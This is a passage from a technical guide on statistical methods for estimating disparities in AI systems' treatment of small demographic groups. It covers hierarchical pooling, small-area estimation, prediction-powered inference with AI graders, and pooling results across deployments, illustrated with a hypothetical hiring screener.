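The size-adaptive test gives each group a direct estimate, which uses only that group's cases. Partial pooling also uses the results of other groups. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across groups, gives the result of a group with n cases a weight of n / (n + λ) and the overall average the rest. If λ is 20, a group's own result has a weight of 20% with 5 cases, 67% with 40 and 89% with 160.

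Pulling every group toward the same average ignores what is already known about related groups. Suppose the employer also records each applicant's sex.

| Combination | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A men | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Group A women | 60 | 22 | 37% |
| Group B men | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Group B women | 12 | 1 | 8% |

Twelve applicants reveal little about group B women, but the employer has records of 28 other people from group B and 60 other women. A hierarchical model uses these records by estimating an effect for each characteristic and a separate deviation for each combination. With sex, race and age, the model is:

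log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = c + β(sex) + β(race) + β(age) + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

- pⱼ is the selection rate for combination j, and the left side is the logarithm of its odds.
- c is a baseline shared by everyone.
- Each β is the effect of one characteristic, which the model estimates from everyone who has it.
- uⱼ is the combination's deviation from the sum of those effects.
- σ is the typical size of the deviations. A small σ means strong pooling.

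In the employer's case, the only characteristics are sex and membership of group A or B. If σ is zero, the two effects add up, and the model estimates that 20% of group B women advance in the long run. As σ increases, the estimate moves toward their own rate of 8%.

| σ | Estimated selection rate for group B women |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 11% |
| No limit | 8% |

A model normally estimates σ from how far the combinations depart from the additive pattern. Four combinations provide only one such departure, so the estimate depends largely on the analyst's prior for σ. Pooling works better with dozens of combinations. With only groups A and B, the employer has almost nothing to pool unless it can obtain records from other organisations.

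### What pooling achieved in experiments

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of hierarchical model to measure disparities between intersecting groups. Such groups shrink quickly as more attributes are combined. Dividing the paper's census data by sex left 9,216 people in the smaller group, but dividing it by sex, nationality and race left five in the smallest.

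Foulds and colleagues measured disparity with ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. For the employer's groups A and B, ε is log(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to 0.22. They estimated ε from 1% of the data and measured how far the result was from a benchmark based on the full dataset. The table shows the average error for five of their methods.

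| Method | Census data | COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Separate estimates with a weak prior | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian model with additive effects only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical model with deviations | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

On the census data, an error of 2.11 means that the estimated ratio between groups was typically wrong by a factor of about eight. The hierarchical model reduced this to 1.4. On the COMPAS data, the simpler additive model did better, and the Bayesian neural network was worse than raw rates on both datasets. Bayesian methods therefore don't help if the model fits the data poorly. The benchmark was the median of all the methods' estimates from full-sized samples, so the experiment partly measured how quickly each method approached the consensus.

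Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a more independent benchmark in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 US hospital admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and tried to recover the true results for 32 combinations of race, age and sex. Nearly half of the combinations had fewer than 25 cases in a sample, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had six.

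Their method, structured regression, starts with the raw result Zₐ for each combination a and chooses the coefficients θ that minimise:

Σₐ (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ × Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The list φₐ contains the combination's race, age group and sex, a marker for that exact combination, and averages of medical factors such as earlier hospital stays. The first term penalises estimates far from the raw results, and dividing by the variance σₐ² gives large groups more influence. The second term penalises large coefficients. When λ is zero, the method returns the raw results, and when λ is very large, it gives every combination the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

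Structured regression was much more accurate than raw results on six measures, including selection rates and false negative rates. The improvement was greatest for combinations with 25 cases or fewer. Two older and simpler pooling methods, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, were about as accurate, so most of the benefit came from pooling rather than from the specific method. The advantage of structured regression is that it can include medical factors and has an established way to calculate confidence intervals.

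Those intervals improved less than the estimates did. They were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Getting a 20% reduction from more data would take about 56% more cases, or 39 in a group instead of 25. A competing Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

Some groups are too small for precise estimates even with pooling. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) used data from several groups to estimate a COVID-19 risk model's error rates, but the intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were still too wide to be useful.

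### When pooling hides the harm

The main objection to pooling is that it assumes a small group is probably like the others, when an evaluator may be looking for a group that differs. If the screener actually advances only 8% of group B women, the hierarchical model with σ at 0.2 estimates their rate at 18%. That estimate leaves out more than four fifths of their disadvantage beyond what the separate effects of group and sex predict.

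Herlihy and colleagues' second experiment examined five commercial speech-recognition systems. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression again pulled both toward the average. This effect can be large. In *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, a study of heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals, raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%, but pooled rates ranged only from 6.3% to 12.2%. Much of the raw variation was probably noise, but the pooled figures alone can't show whether a hospital with a high raw death rate was unlucky or dangerous.

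Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, made a serious mistake of this kind on its Hospital Compare website. The site published death rates for heart-attack patients using a model that pulled every hospital's rate toward the national average. A hospital with few patients therefore got a published rate close to average, almost regardless of its results. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) found that the model understated how much worse low-volume hospitals typically performed.

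George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals and found that small hospitals as a group had clearly higher death rates, though few had enough patients to show this individually. When they let the model's average vary with the number of patients, it estimated that a hospital with ten times as many patients had about 22% lower odds of death, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. The revised model also predicted later deaths far better. George and colleagues argue that shrinkage (pulling estimates toward a shared value) helps only if the value is appropriate for the group, and they criticise the common belief that it can do no harm.

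The same pattern could easily arise with an AI model. If a group was rare in the training data, the model may work worse for it, and the group may also be rare in the evaluation. Pooling would then shift the estimates for the worst-served groups most strongly toward the results of groups the model serves well.

A model can include interaction terms, such as the deviation uⱼ, so that a badly treated combination can stand out, but it also pulls these terms toward zero, most strongly for the smallest groups. Social scientists often want this. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, which divided people into 180 combinations of sex, age, migration background and education, used a hierarchical model partly because it produces fewer false alarms in small groups. Auditors have to weigh that benefit against the harm they may miss. With σ at 0.5, the estimate for group B women would fall from 14%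 to 9% after ten years of records at the same rates. The interaction term would reveal the problem, but only after the screener had handled 120 group B women.

Every evaluation that uses pooling should report raw counts beside the pooled estimates, which takes little effort. A reader who sees "1 of 12 advanced" next to an estimate of 14% can tell that pooling has softened an alarming result, but not whether the softening was right. If the long-run rate for group B women were 20%, at most one of the 12 would advance in about 27% of years. An evaluator with dozens of small groups will therefore find some alarming counts by chance, which is the problem pooling was meant to solve.

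Evaluators can also test whether the statistical model fits. Herlihy and colleagues compared simpler and more complex models to see whether adding characteristics or interactions improved the fit. In the diabetes data, they found no detectable variation in false negative rates between groups, but they attributed this to small samples and did not conclude that the rates were equal. Their speech data had 4,282 recordings from only 105 people. They found an interaction between race and sex when they treated the recordings as independent, but the evidence for it disappeared when they averaged each person's recordings first. Evaluators can therefore miss a real interaction when data are scarce, or find a doubtful one when they treat repeated measurements of the same person as independent.

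The check that exposed the Hospital Compare problem has more power because it combines small groups. An evaluator adds up the model's predictions for all of them and compares the total with what happened, preferably in data not used to fit the model. If small groups together do worse than predicted, the evaluator can change the value toward which the model pulls their estimates, as George and colleagues did. Survey statisticians use a similar approach in the Fay–Herriot model, which pulls each estimate toward a prediction based on outside information. But a combined check finds only problems that many small groups share. If the screener treats only group B women badly, their 12 applications will barely affect the total.

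## How does small-area estimation bring in outside information?

A pooled estimate for group B women depends on the value the model pulls it toward. In the previous section, that value came from other applicants' results. Small-area estimation can also use facts from outside the sample to predict the group's likely result.

Survey statisticians developed small-area estimation because a survey large enough to produce estimates for every US state may reach only a few households in a given town. In the 1970s, the US Census Bureau needed income figures for places with fewer than 1,000 people. Sample estimates for these places were very noisy, and using the surrounding county's average ignored real differences between towns. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot combined each place's sample estimate with a prediction from a regression, which gave a smaller average error than either the sample estimate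 or the county average. The Bureau adopted their method, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts. According to *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021), a US government programme also uses the method to estimate poverty in each county.

### The Fay–Herriot model

The model has two equations:

zᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ ~ Normal(0, dᵢ)

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + vᵢ, where vᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

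- zᵢ is the direct estimate for group or site i, and θᵢ is the true value.
- dᵢ is the variance of the direct estimate (its standard error squared), which the model treats as known.
- xᵢ is an outside fact about the group or site. A model can include several.
- β₀ and β₁ turn that fact into a prediction, and are the same for every group.
- vᵢ is the part of the true value that the regression fails to predict, and σ² is its variance between groups.

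The best estimate is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the regression's prediction. The weight on the direct estimate is:

w = σ² / (σ² + dᵢ)

The employer's 15-point gap has a standard error of 7.9 points, so d is about 62. Suppose other comparable employers using the same screener have an average gap of 4 points, and their true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then σ² is 25 and w is 25 / 87, or 0.29. The estimate is 0.29 × 15 + 0.71 × 4, or about 7 points. Its standard deviation is about 4 points, roughly half the original standard error, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 15.

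The most sceptical prior in the previous section also had a standard deviation of 5 points, but it was centred on zero and gave an estimate of 4 points. Replacing it with a prior based on other employers' results raises the chance that the gap exceeds 5 points from 44% to about 70%.

The example has no xᵢ, so every employer gets the same prediction. Suppose the gap is larger at employers that recruit mainly for technical jobs, averaging 9 points with a standard deviation of 3. If this employer is one of them, w falls to 0.13, the estimate rises to almost 10 points, and the interval runs from 4 to 15. A useful outside fact therefore improves the prediction and reduces the uncertainty around it.

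The analyst can't calculate σ² directly from the measured gaps, because sampling error inflates their spread, as Lum and colleagues found. Here it would raise the standard deviation from 5 points to 9.3, and using that figure would double the weight on the employer's own result. Fay and Herriot instead looked for the σ² that satisfies:

Σᵢ (zᵢ − predictionᵢ)² / (σ² + dᵢ) = m − p

Here m is the number of groups and p is the number of regression coefficients. The method needs many groups. With records from only 20 such employers, it would estimate σ² as zero nearly a fifth of the time, and the model would then give the employer's own records no weight. Bayesian versions reduce this problem by averaging over a range of plausible values for σ².

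A second weakness affects the smallest groups. If none of the 12 group B women had advanced, the usual estimate of dᵢ would be zero, so w would be 1 and the model would use the 0% rate from 12 people as if it were exact. The hierarchical model in the previous section avoids this because it uses the counts directly instead of treating an estimated variance as known.

### Grading every case cheaply

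Outside information can also describe individual cases, which is useful when a deployment has many cases but few known outcomes. Suppose the screener's vendor wants to know how often the model wrongly rejects people from group B. The vendor's 1,000 customers together reject 30,000 people from group B a year, too many for experts to reread.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine a cheap grader's scores with a small number of human grades. It takes four steps:

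1. An automated grader, such as a language model, scores every case.
2. Human reviewers grade a random sample of the cases without seeing those scores.
3. The evaluator subtracts the grader's score from the human grade for each sampled case, and averages the differences.
4. The evaluator adds this average difference to the grader's average over all cases.

Suppose the vendor's grader marks 20% of the 30,000 rejections as wrong. Reviewers reread 100 of them and mark 26 as wrong, while the grader marks only 18 of the same 100. The grader's rate is 8 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20 + 8, or 28%. This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the grader is. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator".

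The precision of the estimate depends on how much the differences vary from case to case. The table compares two graders that each mark 18 of the 100 cases. The good grader often marks the same cases as the reviewers, while the poor one does so only slightly more often than it would by chance.

| | Good grader | Poor grader |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that both the reviewers and the grader mark | 15 | 6 |
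| Cases that only the reviewers mark | 11 | 20 |
| Cases that only the grader marks | 3 | 12 |
| Standard error using the 100 human grades alone | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Standard error with the full correction | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Tuned slope | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Standard error with the tuned slope | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |

Using the poor grader loses as much precision as discarding 39 of the 100 human grades. Its errors vary so much that measuring them adds more noise than its 30,000 scores remove. When a grader's scores vary as much as the human grades, the full correction helps only if the correlation between the two is above 0.5.

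*PPI++* (2023) limits this damage by adding a slope, λ, that controls how much the grader counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on all cases − grader's average on the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the original method, and when λ is 0, the grader's scores have no effect on the estimate. The best λ is the covariance of the human grades and the grader's scores, divided by the variance of the scores. For the good grader, the estimate becomes 26 + 0.70 × (20 − 18), or 27.4%. For the poor one, it is 26.2%, almost the same as the reviewers' figure.

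The tuned method is sure to improve on human grades alone only in large samples, though *PPI++* presents the improvement as universal. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimating λ from a few grades adds error. For normally distributed grades, the method helps only if the grader's correlation with humans is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human grades. This threshold is 0.28 with 15 grades and 0.10 with 100. The poor grader's correlation is about 0.08, so a vendor with 100 grades would probably do slightly better using the human grades alone.

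The tuned method can also make results look too certain. In an experiment on protein data with a strong predictor and 20 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues attribute this to using the same labels to choose λ and to measure the error. Splitting the labels in half, and using each half to tune λ for the other, gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often.

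As a practical rule, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human grades in each group, with an absolute minimum of 15. It also advises against using a grader whose squared correlation with human grades is below 0.2, and recommends aiming for at least 0.4. It gives a formula for the number of human grades that the combined data are worth:

effective number = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

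Here ρ is the correlation and N is the total number of cases. With the good grader, the vendor's 100 human grades are as informative as about 160 would be alone. The employer would gain much less because it rejected only 30 people from group B. If a recruiter reread 15 of their applications, those 15 grades would be as informative as about 18 with the same grader.

Rereading all 30 would be simpler for the recruiter and would remove the sampling error from the year's figure, but it would leave uncertainty about how the screener tends to treat group B. Mozer warns that the intervals for these two quantities differ, so an evaluator should decide in advance which one to estimate.

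### Combining both kinds of information

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) fed the corrected estimates into a Fay–Herriot model, a method they called prediction-powered smoothing. The method uses outside information twice, first to correct each group's estimate and then to predict the value toward which the model pulls that estimate.

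They tested the method on phi-4, a Microsoft language model whose answers to 9,324 benchmark questions were already known. The questions covered 34 task types, and they tried to estimate phi-4's accuracy on each from about 27 answers. They used each question's difficulty, measured by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly, in place of a grader's score. They repeated the experiment with 100 random samples and added one component at a time. The root mean squared error is the typical distance between the estimated and true accuracy, so 0.082 means about 8 percentage points.

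| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 0.082 |
| Add pooling toward the overall average | 0.080 |
| Add the correction for question difficulty | 0.072 |
| Pool toward a prediction from each task type's average difficulty | 0.061 |
| Add pooling between task types from the same benchmark | 0.059 |

Pooling toward the overall average provided only about 7% of the total improvement, and question difficulty provided almost 90%. All the components together reduced error slightly less than doubling the number of answers, which would have lowered the error of the direct estimates to 0.056.

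The formula for w may explain why pooling alone did so little. If accuracy varies widely between task types, σ² is large, and the model barely changes the direct estimates. In the employer's example, by contrast, the true gaps vary less than the sampling error, and pooling alone cuts the uncertainty nearly in half. Simple pooling also worked well in the hospital readmissions experiment described earlier. Pooling alone can therefore be useful, but it is likely to help little when groups differ a lot.

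Kawano and colleagues also replaced question difficulty with the answers of a single earlier model. They tried a mathematics specialist and a small general-purpose model, whose results correlated with phi-4's at only 0.31 and 0.33. Applying the full correction with either model raised the error of the direct estimates from 0.082 to about 0.105, and a tuned slope of about a third brought it back to about 0.08. The two models were almost equally weak on individual questions, but the general-purpose model's average on each task type predicted phi-4's accuracy on that type much better. A grader's accuracy on single cases therefore doesn't show how well it predicts differences between groups.

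In a second experiment, they used 68,371 chatbot responses that people had rated from 1 to 100 for a research project called PRISM. They divided the responses into 63 domains, one for each pairing of 21 language models with three types of conversation, and sampled a tenth of the ratings. A small OpenAI model predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. In the quarter of domains with the least data, 95% intervals from one sample averaged 15 points with direct estimates, 12 with the tuned correction and 7 with smoothing.

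An improvement this large is unlikely in most deployments, because the model also used facts about each response, including whether the user had picked it over an alternative. Users gave the responses they picked an average of 82 points and the others 54, so knowing whether a response was picked was almost like knowing its rating. Across 100 samples, smoothing reduced the average error from 2.5 points to 1.5 with these facts, but only to 2.3 with the AI grader alone.

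Neither experiment compared demographic groups. Question difficulty is a natural predictor of how well a model answers, but it is much less clear which outside facts would predict how an AI screener treats a particular group.

### Checking a pooled estimate without knowing the truth

The best method varies with the data, so an evaluator needs a way to choose one. Five-part cross-validation calculates each method's estimate from four fifths of the graded cases and compares it with a direct estimate from the remaining fifth. This comparison is misleading in small groups because the direct estimate is so noisy. If the employer holds out 8 of its 40 group B applicants, their selection rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even a perfect estimate would appear to be wrong by about that much.

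Kawano and colleagues derived a score that removes this noise:

squared error ≈ average of (candidate − held-out estimate)² − variance of the held-out estimate + 2 × covariance of the two

Differences between the five parts show only some of the noise, because the parts come from one sample and share its overall error. The researchers estimate that shared error separately. In the PRISM experiment, the new score put the chosen method's error at 1.07 times its true value on average. Ordinary cross-validation chose equally good methods but overstated the error fourfold. The advantage of the new score is that the evaluator can better judge how far to trust the result.

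The score combines the errors of all groups, so a method can get the best score while estimating a small group poorly. The PRISM experiment weighted each domain by its share of the responses. An evaluator looking for disparities should give small groups at least as much weight as large ones.

### Why reviewers need a random sample

All these methods assume a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal. To balance the groups, the employer could review all 30 of its group B rejections and a random 32 of the 96 from group A. Each reviewed case from group A would then count three times in any overall figure.

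Many organisations instead review cases that attract a complaint or trigger an automatic flag. Suppose 28% of the screener's rejections are wrong in each group, but wrongly rejected applicants are twice as likely to complain as correctly rejected ones in group B and three times as likely in group A. Reviewers who read only complaints would find that the rejection was wrong in 44% of the group B cases they read and 54% of the group A cases, a 10-point gap caused entirely by who complains.

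Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't remove the bias of an unrepresentative sample. Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which responses that users had not chosen were about twice as likely to appear as those they had chosen. The resulting bias in average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and far fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Prediction-powered inference can't correct this bias, because it estimates the grader's errors from the same unrepresentative cases. Complaints are still a good way to find individual mistakes, but they can't show how common those mistakes are in each group.

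### When the grader is biased against a small group

A grader can agree well with humans overall and still produce false disparities. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics, which trained raters had scored almost equally. Six language models graded the essays, and their average score had what researchers usually call "substantial" agreement with the human ratings. But the models graded one topic more leniently and another more strictly, so a standard test found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After a correction based on 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays for human grading, the corrected method reported a false difference in 3.7%, the same rate as using the human grades alone.

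The evaluator has to calculate the correction separately for each group. Suppose the vendor's grader understates wrongful rejections by 8 points in group B but by only 1 point in group A. If the vendor applies one shared correction to both groups, the correction cancels out when the vendor subtracts one group's rate from the other's, and the estimated gap is 7 points too small. Mozer proves that this bias equals the difference between the grader's average errors in the two groups, so collecting more human grades cannot remove it.

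But with few human grades, a separate correction for each group is very imprecise. If reviewers had graded only 15 rejections from group B, the good grader's correction would have a standard error of about 9 points, more than the 7-point bias it is supposed to remove. Smoothing reduces that uncertainty but can bring some of the bias back. Kawano and colleagues correct each group with its own labels, but their model then pulls the estimate toward a prediction based partly on the grader's uncorrected average for the group. If that prediction has a weight of 70% and treats the grader's average as accurate, about 5 of the 7 points of bias return.

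Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found a safer way to use labels from other groups. Their method uses those labels to fit a curve that converts the grader's scores into likely human grades. It then corrects the result with the target group's own labels, so differences between groups make the estimate less precise but don't bias it in large samples. They tested the method on language models' answers to questions about the 2024 US presidential election, measuring how much the substance of an answer changed when the prompt described the user's demographics or politics. Using labels from other comparisons gave narrower intervals when each comparison had few labels of its own. But they also proved that in large samples the method improves on the tuned slope only if the relationship between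 scores and human grades is curved.

All these methods still need human grades from the group being evaluated, so an evaluator who suspects bias against a small group should spend most of the review budget on that group's cases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates an AI grader against human preferences, warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. The method also inherits any flaws in the human labels. If the recruiters and the AI grader undervalue the same group B applicants by the same amount, the average difference between their grades is zero, and the correction leaves the bias in place.

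## When can one deployment learn from the records of others?

The estimate of about 7 points for the employer's gap assumes that true gaps at other employers average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 5. If the standard deviation were 12, the same weighting formula would give about 12 points, even with the employer's own records unchanged, because the other employers' gaps would be less informative about this employer's gap.

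| Standard deviation of true gaps between employers | Weight on the employer's own gap | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 4 points | Exactly 4 |
| 5 points | 29% | 7 points | −1 to 15 |
| 12 points | 70% | 12 points | −1 to 25 |
| No limit | 100% | 15 points | 0 to 30 |

An evaluator with records from many sites can merge them, analyze each site separately, or pool them partially. Merging assumes that every site has the same gap, as in the top row. Separate analysis corresponds to the bottom row, and partial pooling covers the cases in between.

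The employer can't tell from its own records which row applies. Its 15-point gap combines sampling error with whatever makes this employer different, and a gap of that size is almost equally probable whether the standard deviation of true gaps is 5 points or 12. Only other employers' results can show which is right. If 20 of them each had 160 applicants in one group and 40 in the other, their measured gaps would have a standard deviation of about 9 points in the first case and about 14 in the second, which is usually a large enough difference to notice.

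### How merged records mislead

Two deployments of the same model may not be comparable, for example because they use different thresholds. Suppose the screener scores group B 0.4 standard deviations lower than group A on average, and each group's scores follow a normal curve. An employer whose threshold lets 40% of group A advance will advance about 26% of group B, a gap of 14 points. An employer that advances only 5% of group A will advance about 2% of group B, a gap of 3 points. The model scores people the same way at both employers, but one gap is almost five times the other. The odds ratios, 0.52 and 0.40, are much closer, so an evaluator who pools sites with different thresholds may do better to pool odds ratios than gaps.

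Prompts can also create differences between deployments. If one employer tells a language model to prefer unbroken work histories, the model may mark down parents and carers in that deployment but not in others. The jobs and applicants vary too.

Merging records can even reverse the direction of a disparity. This could happen if a second employer uses the same screener with a more lenient threshold and most of its applicants are from group B.

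| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Group B's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original employer | 64 of 160 (40%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 points |
| Lenient employer | 32 of 40 (80%) | 104 of 160 (65%) | 15 points |
| Merged records | 96 of 200 (48%) | 114 of 200 (57%) | −9 points |

Group B is 15 points behind at each employer but 9 points ahead in the merged records, because most of group B applied where advancing was easier. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

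The usual remedy is to stratify, which means comparing the groups within each site and only then combining the results. The Mantel–Haenszel method takes a weighted average of the gaps:

combined gap = Σᵢ wᵢ × gapᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = (group A applicants × group B applicants) / all applicants at site i

Both employers have a weight of 160 × 40 / 200, or 32, so the combined gap is the average of their two gaps, 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 26. The matching significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01. Tested separately, the two employers have p-values of 0.08 and 0.07, so neither shows a significant disparity.

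The method also works with sites that are far too small to evaluate individually. A hundred employers, each with eight applicants from group A and two from group B, would together have as much weight as five employers the size of the original one. A site with no applicants from group B has zero weight, however many applicants it has in total.

However, Mantel–Haenszel produces only an average. If one employer's screener put group B 15 points behind and another's put it 15 points ahead, the combined gap would be zero. An evaluator should therefore also check how much the gaps vary between employers.

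### A hiring vendor whose overall figures looked fair

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found hidden disparities of this kind in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A model scored how each applicant played, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

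Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the usual threshold of 0.8. The researchers then examined each position separately, and counted a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, they found disparities in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants and 5.3% of the 883 they could test for Asian applicants. About a quarter of Black people's applications went to the affected positions. If pymetrics had recommended those applications at the rate of the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513.

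Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which narrowly passes, but one in six of the positions tested had a disparity. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana describes how this can happen. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced.

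Low volume limited this study too, despite its millions of applications. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so they could test fewer than half of the positions for disparities affecting Black applicants. They expect their figures to understate the problem. However, the test compares each group with whichever group had the highest selection rate at that position, which inflates chance differences. The correction for multiple tests doesn't account for this, so some flagged positions may be false alarms. Partial pooling across positions would help by estimating how much the true gaps vary.

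The vendor's data came from 555 models, only 42 of which served more than one company. Each client influenced its model by choosing at least 50 current employees as examples of good hires. An auditor who merges all of a vendor's records may therefore be averaging over hundreds of models. Bommasani and colleagues think New York City's guidance on hiring tools tells auditors to merge records in this way.

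### How SureMap pools results from several clients

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a partial-pooling method for clients that buy the same model and each evaluate it on their own small sample. It estimates a separate result for every group at every client. With two characteristics, sex and age, the prior for one client is:

μ(g) = θ(g) + τ₀ζ₀ + τ₁ζ(sex) + τ₂ζ(age) + τ₃ζ(g)

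- μ(g) is the true result for group g at this client, such as an error rate or selection rate.
- θ(g) is the centre, the value toward which the method pulls the group's result.
- Each ζ is a random draw from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. All the client's groups share ζ₀, groups of the same sex share ζ(sex), groups of the same age share ζ(age), and ζ(g) belongs to one group alone.
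- Each τ sets the typical size of one kind of difference. If τ₁ is near zero, for example, the method expects sex alone to make little difference.

The term τ₀ζ₀ helps prevent the reversal in the two-employer example. If an employer has low selection rates for every group, the method can attribute this to the employer's strictness rather than to the groups that apply there.

To choose the τ values, SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates how far a set of estimates is from the truth without knowing the truth:

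estimated error = (σ² / d) × [Σ n(g) × (estimate(g) − raw(g))² / σ² − d + 2 × Σ s(g)]

Here d is the number of groups, n(g) is the number of cases in group g, and σ² is the variance of a single case, which the method assumes is the same in every group. The sensitivity s(g) is how far a group's estimate moves when its raw result moves by one point. If the estimates repeat the raw results, the squared differences are zero and every s(g) is 1, so the estimated error is σ², the ordinary sampling error weighted by group size. Pooling reduces the sensitivities but moves the estimates away from the raw results. A computer searches for the τ values with the lowest estimated error. This search uses every case, whereas cross-validation has to hold some back.

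With a single client, SureMap sets the centres to zero and uses only that client's groups. With several clients, it adds up their estimated errors and calculates the centres from all their results. Khodak and colleagues first tried choosing the centres by minimising the error formula directly, but this worked badly with five clients or fewer. With one client, the centre with the lowest estimated error is the client's own raw result, so nothing is pooled. They solved this by giving the centres a prior of the same form.

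They tested SureMap by drawing small samples from five large datasets and comparing its estimates with the results in the full data.

| Data | Clients | Model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients | 1 | Predict whether a hospital discharges a patient | More accurate than all rivals, especially for small groups |
| Adult census records | 1 | Predict income above $50,000 | More accurate than all rivals, especially for small groups |
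| Common Voice recordings | 1 | Transcribe speech | About as accurate as a James–Stein method |
| State census records | 50 states and territories | Predict income above $50,000 | Typical error half that of raw results |
| Common Voice, divided by content | 20 clusters | Transcribe speech | Raw results had 2 to 3.5 times as much error |

The error figures for the last two datasets come from samples of one tenth of the data. The gain from pooling was large, since halving the error of a raw rate would normally take four times as many cases. But SureMap was less accurate than raw results in two of the 50 states and territories. A simpler James–Stein method usually helped less but improved the results everywhere, which might suit a regulator who cares more about avoiding harm to any one site than about average accuracy.

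With results from just one other client, SureMap was more accurate than every single-client method. On the speech data, competing methods needed at least five clients to do so. The hypothetical employer shouldn't expect as much from one partner, because two employers that record only groups A and B would provide four selection rates from which to estimate the τ values. In the census test, even two clients provided many comparisons because each state had up to 54 combinations of race, sex and age.

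Khodak and colleagues did not score groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, which left the hardest cases out of the tests. Like other pooling methods, SureMap tends to understate disparities, so the researchers advise evaluators to check confidence intervals as well. SureMap lost its advantage when the measure of error could take extreme values.

### Using earlier years and related measures

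An employer that cannot access other employers' records can still use its own from previous years. Merging them with this year's records enlarges the sample but can hide recent changes. Elliott, McCaffrey and colleagues (2009) instead adapted the Kalman filter in *Improving Disparity Estimates for Rare Racial/Ethnic Groups*. Each year, the filter predicts the current value from earlier results, then moves that prediction toward the new result. The adjustment is larger when the new result is precise or when the true value tends to change quickly.

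The filter was applied to health survey data from 1997 to 2004 on American Indians and Alaska Natives and on Chinese Americans. For 18 of 19 health outcomes, it reduced the error of the current year's estimate by 20–35% in each group, the same reduction that enlarging that year's sample by 56–135% would give. Because the filter combined years within each group, it did not pull small groups' estimates toward the majority's.

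Suppose the employer's true gap typically changes by 5 points a year. After many years of records, the filter would give the latest year a weight of about 46%, the year before 25% and the year before that 13%. The standard error would fall from 7.9 points to 5.4. But past records are useful only while the screener stays roughly the same. If the vendor replaced the model and eliminated a steady 15-point gap, the filter would still estimate a gap of about 8 points, on average, in the first year. The evaluator should restart the filter, or allow for a large change, whenever the vendor updates the model or the employer changes the threshold or prompt.

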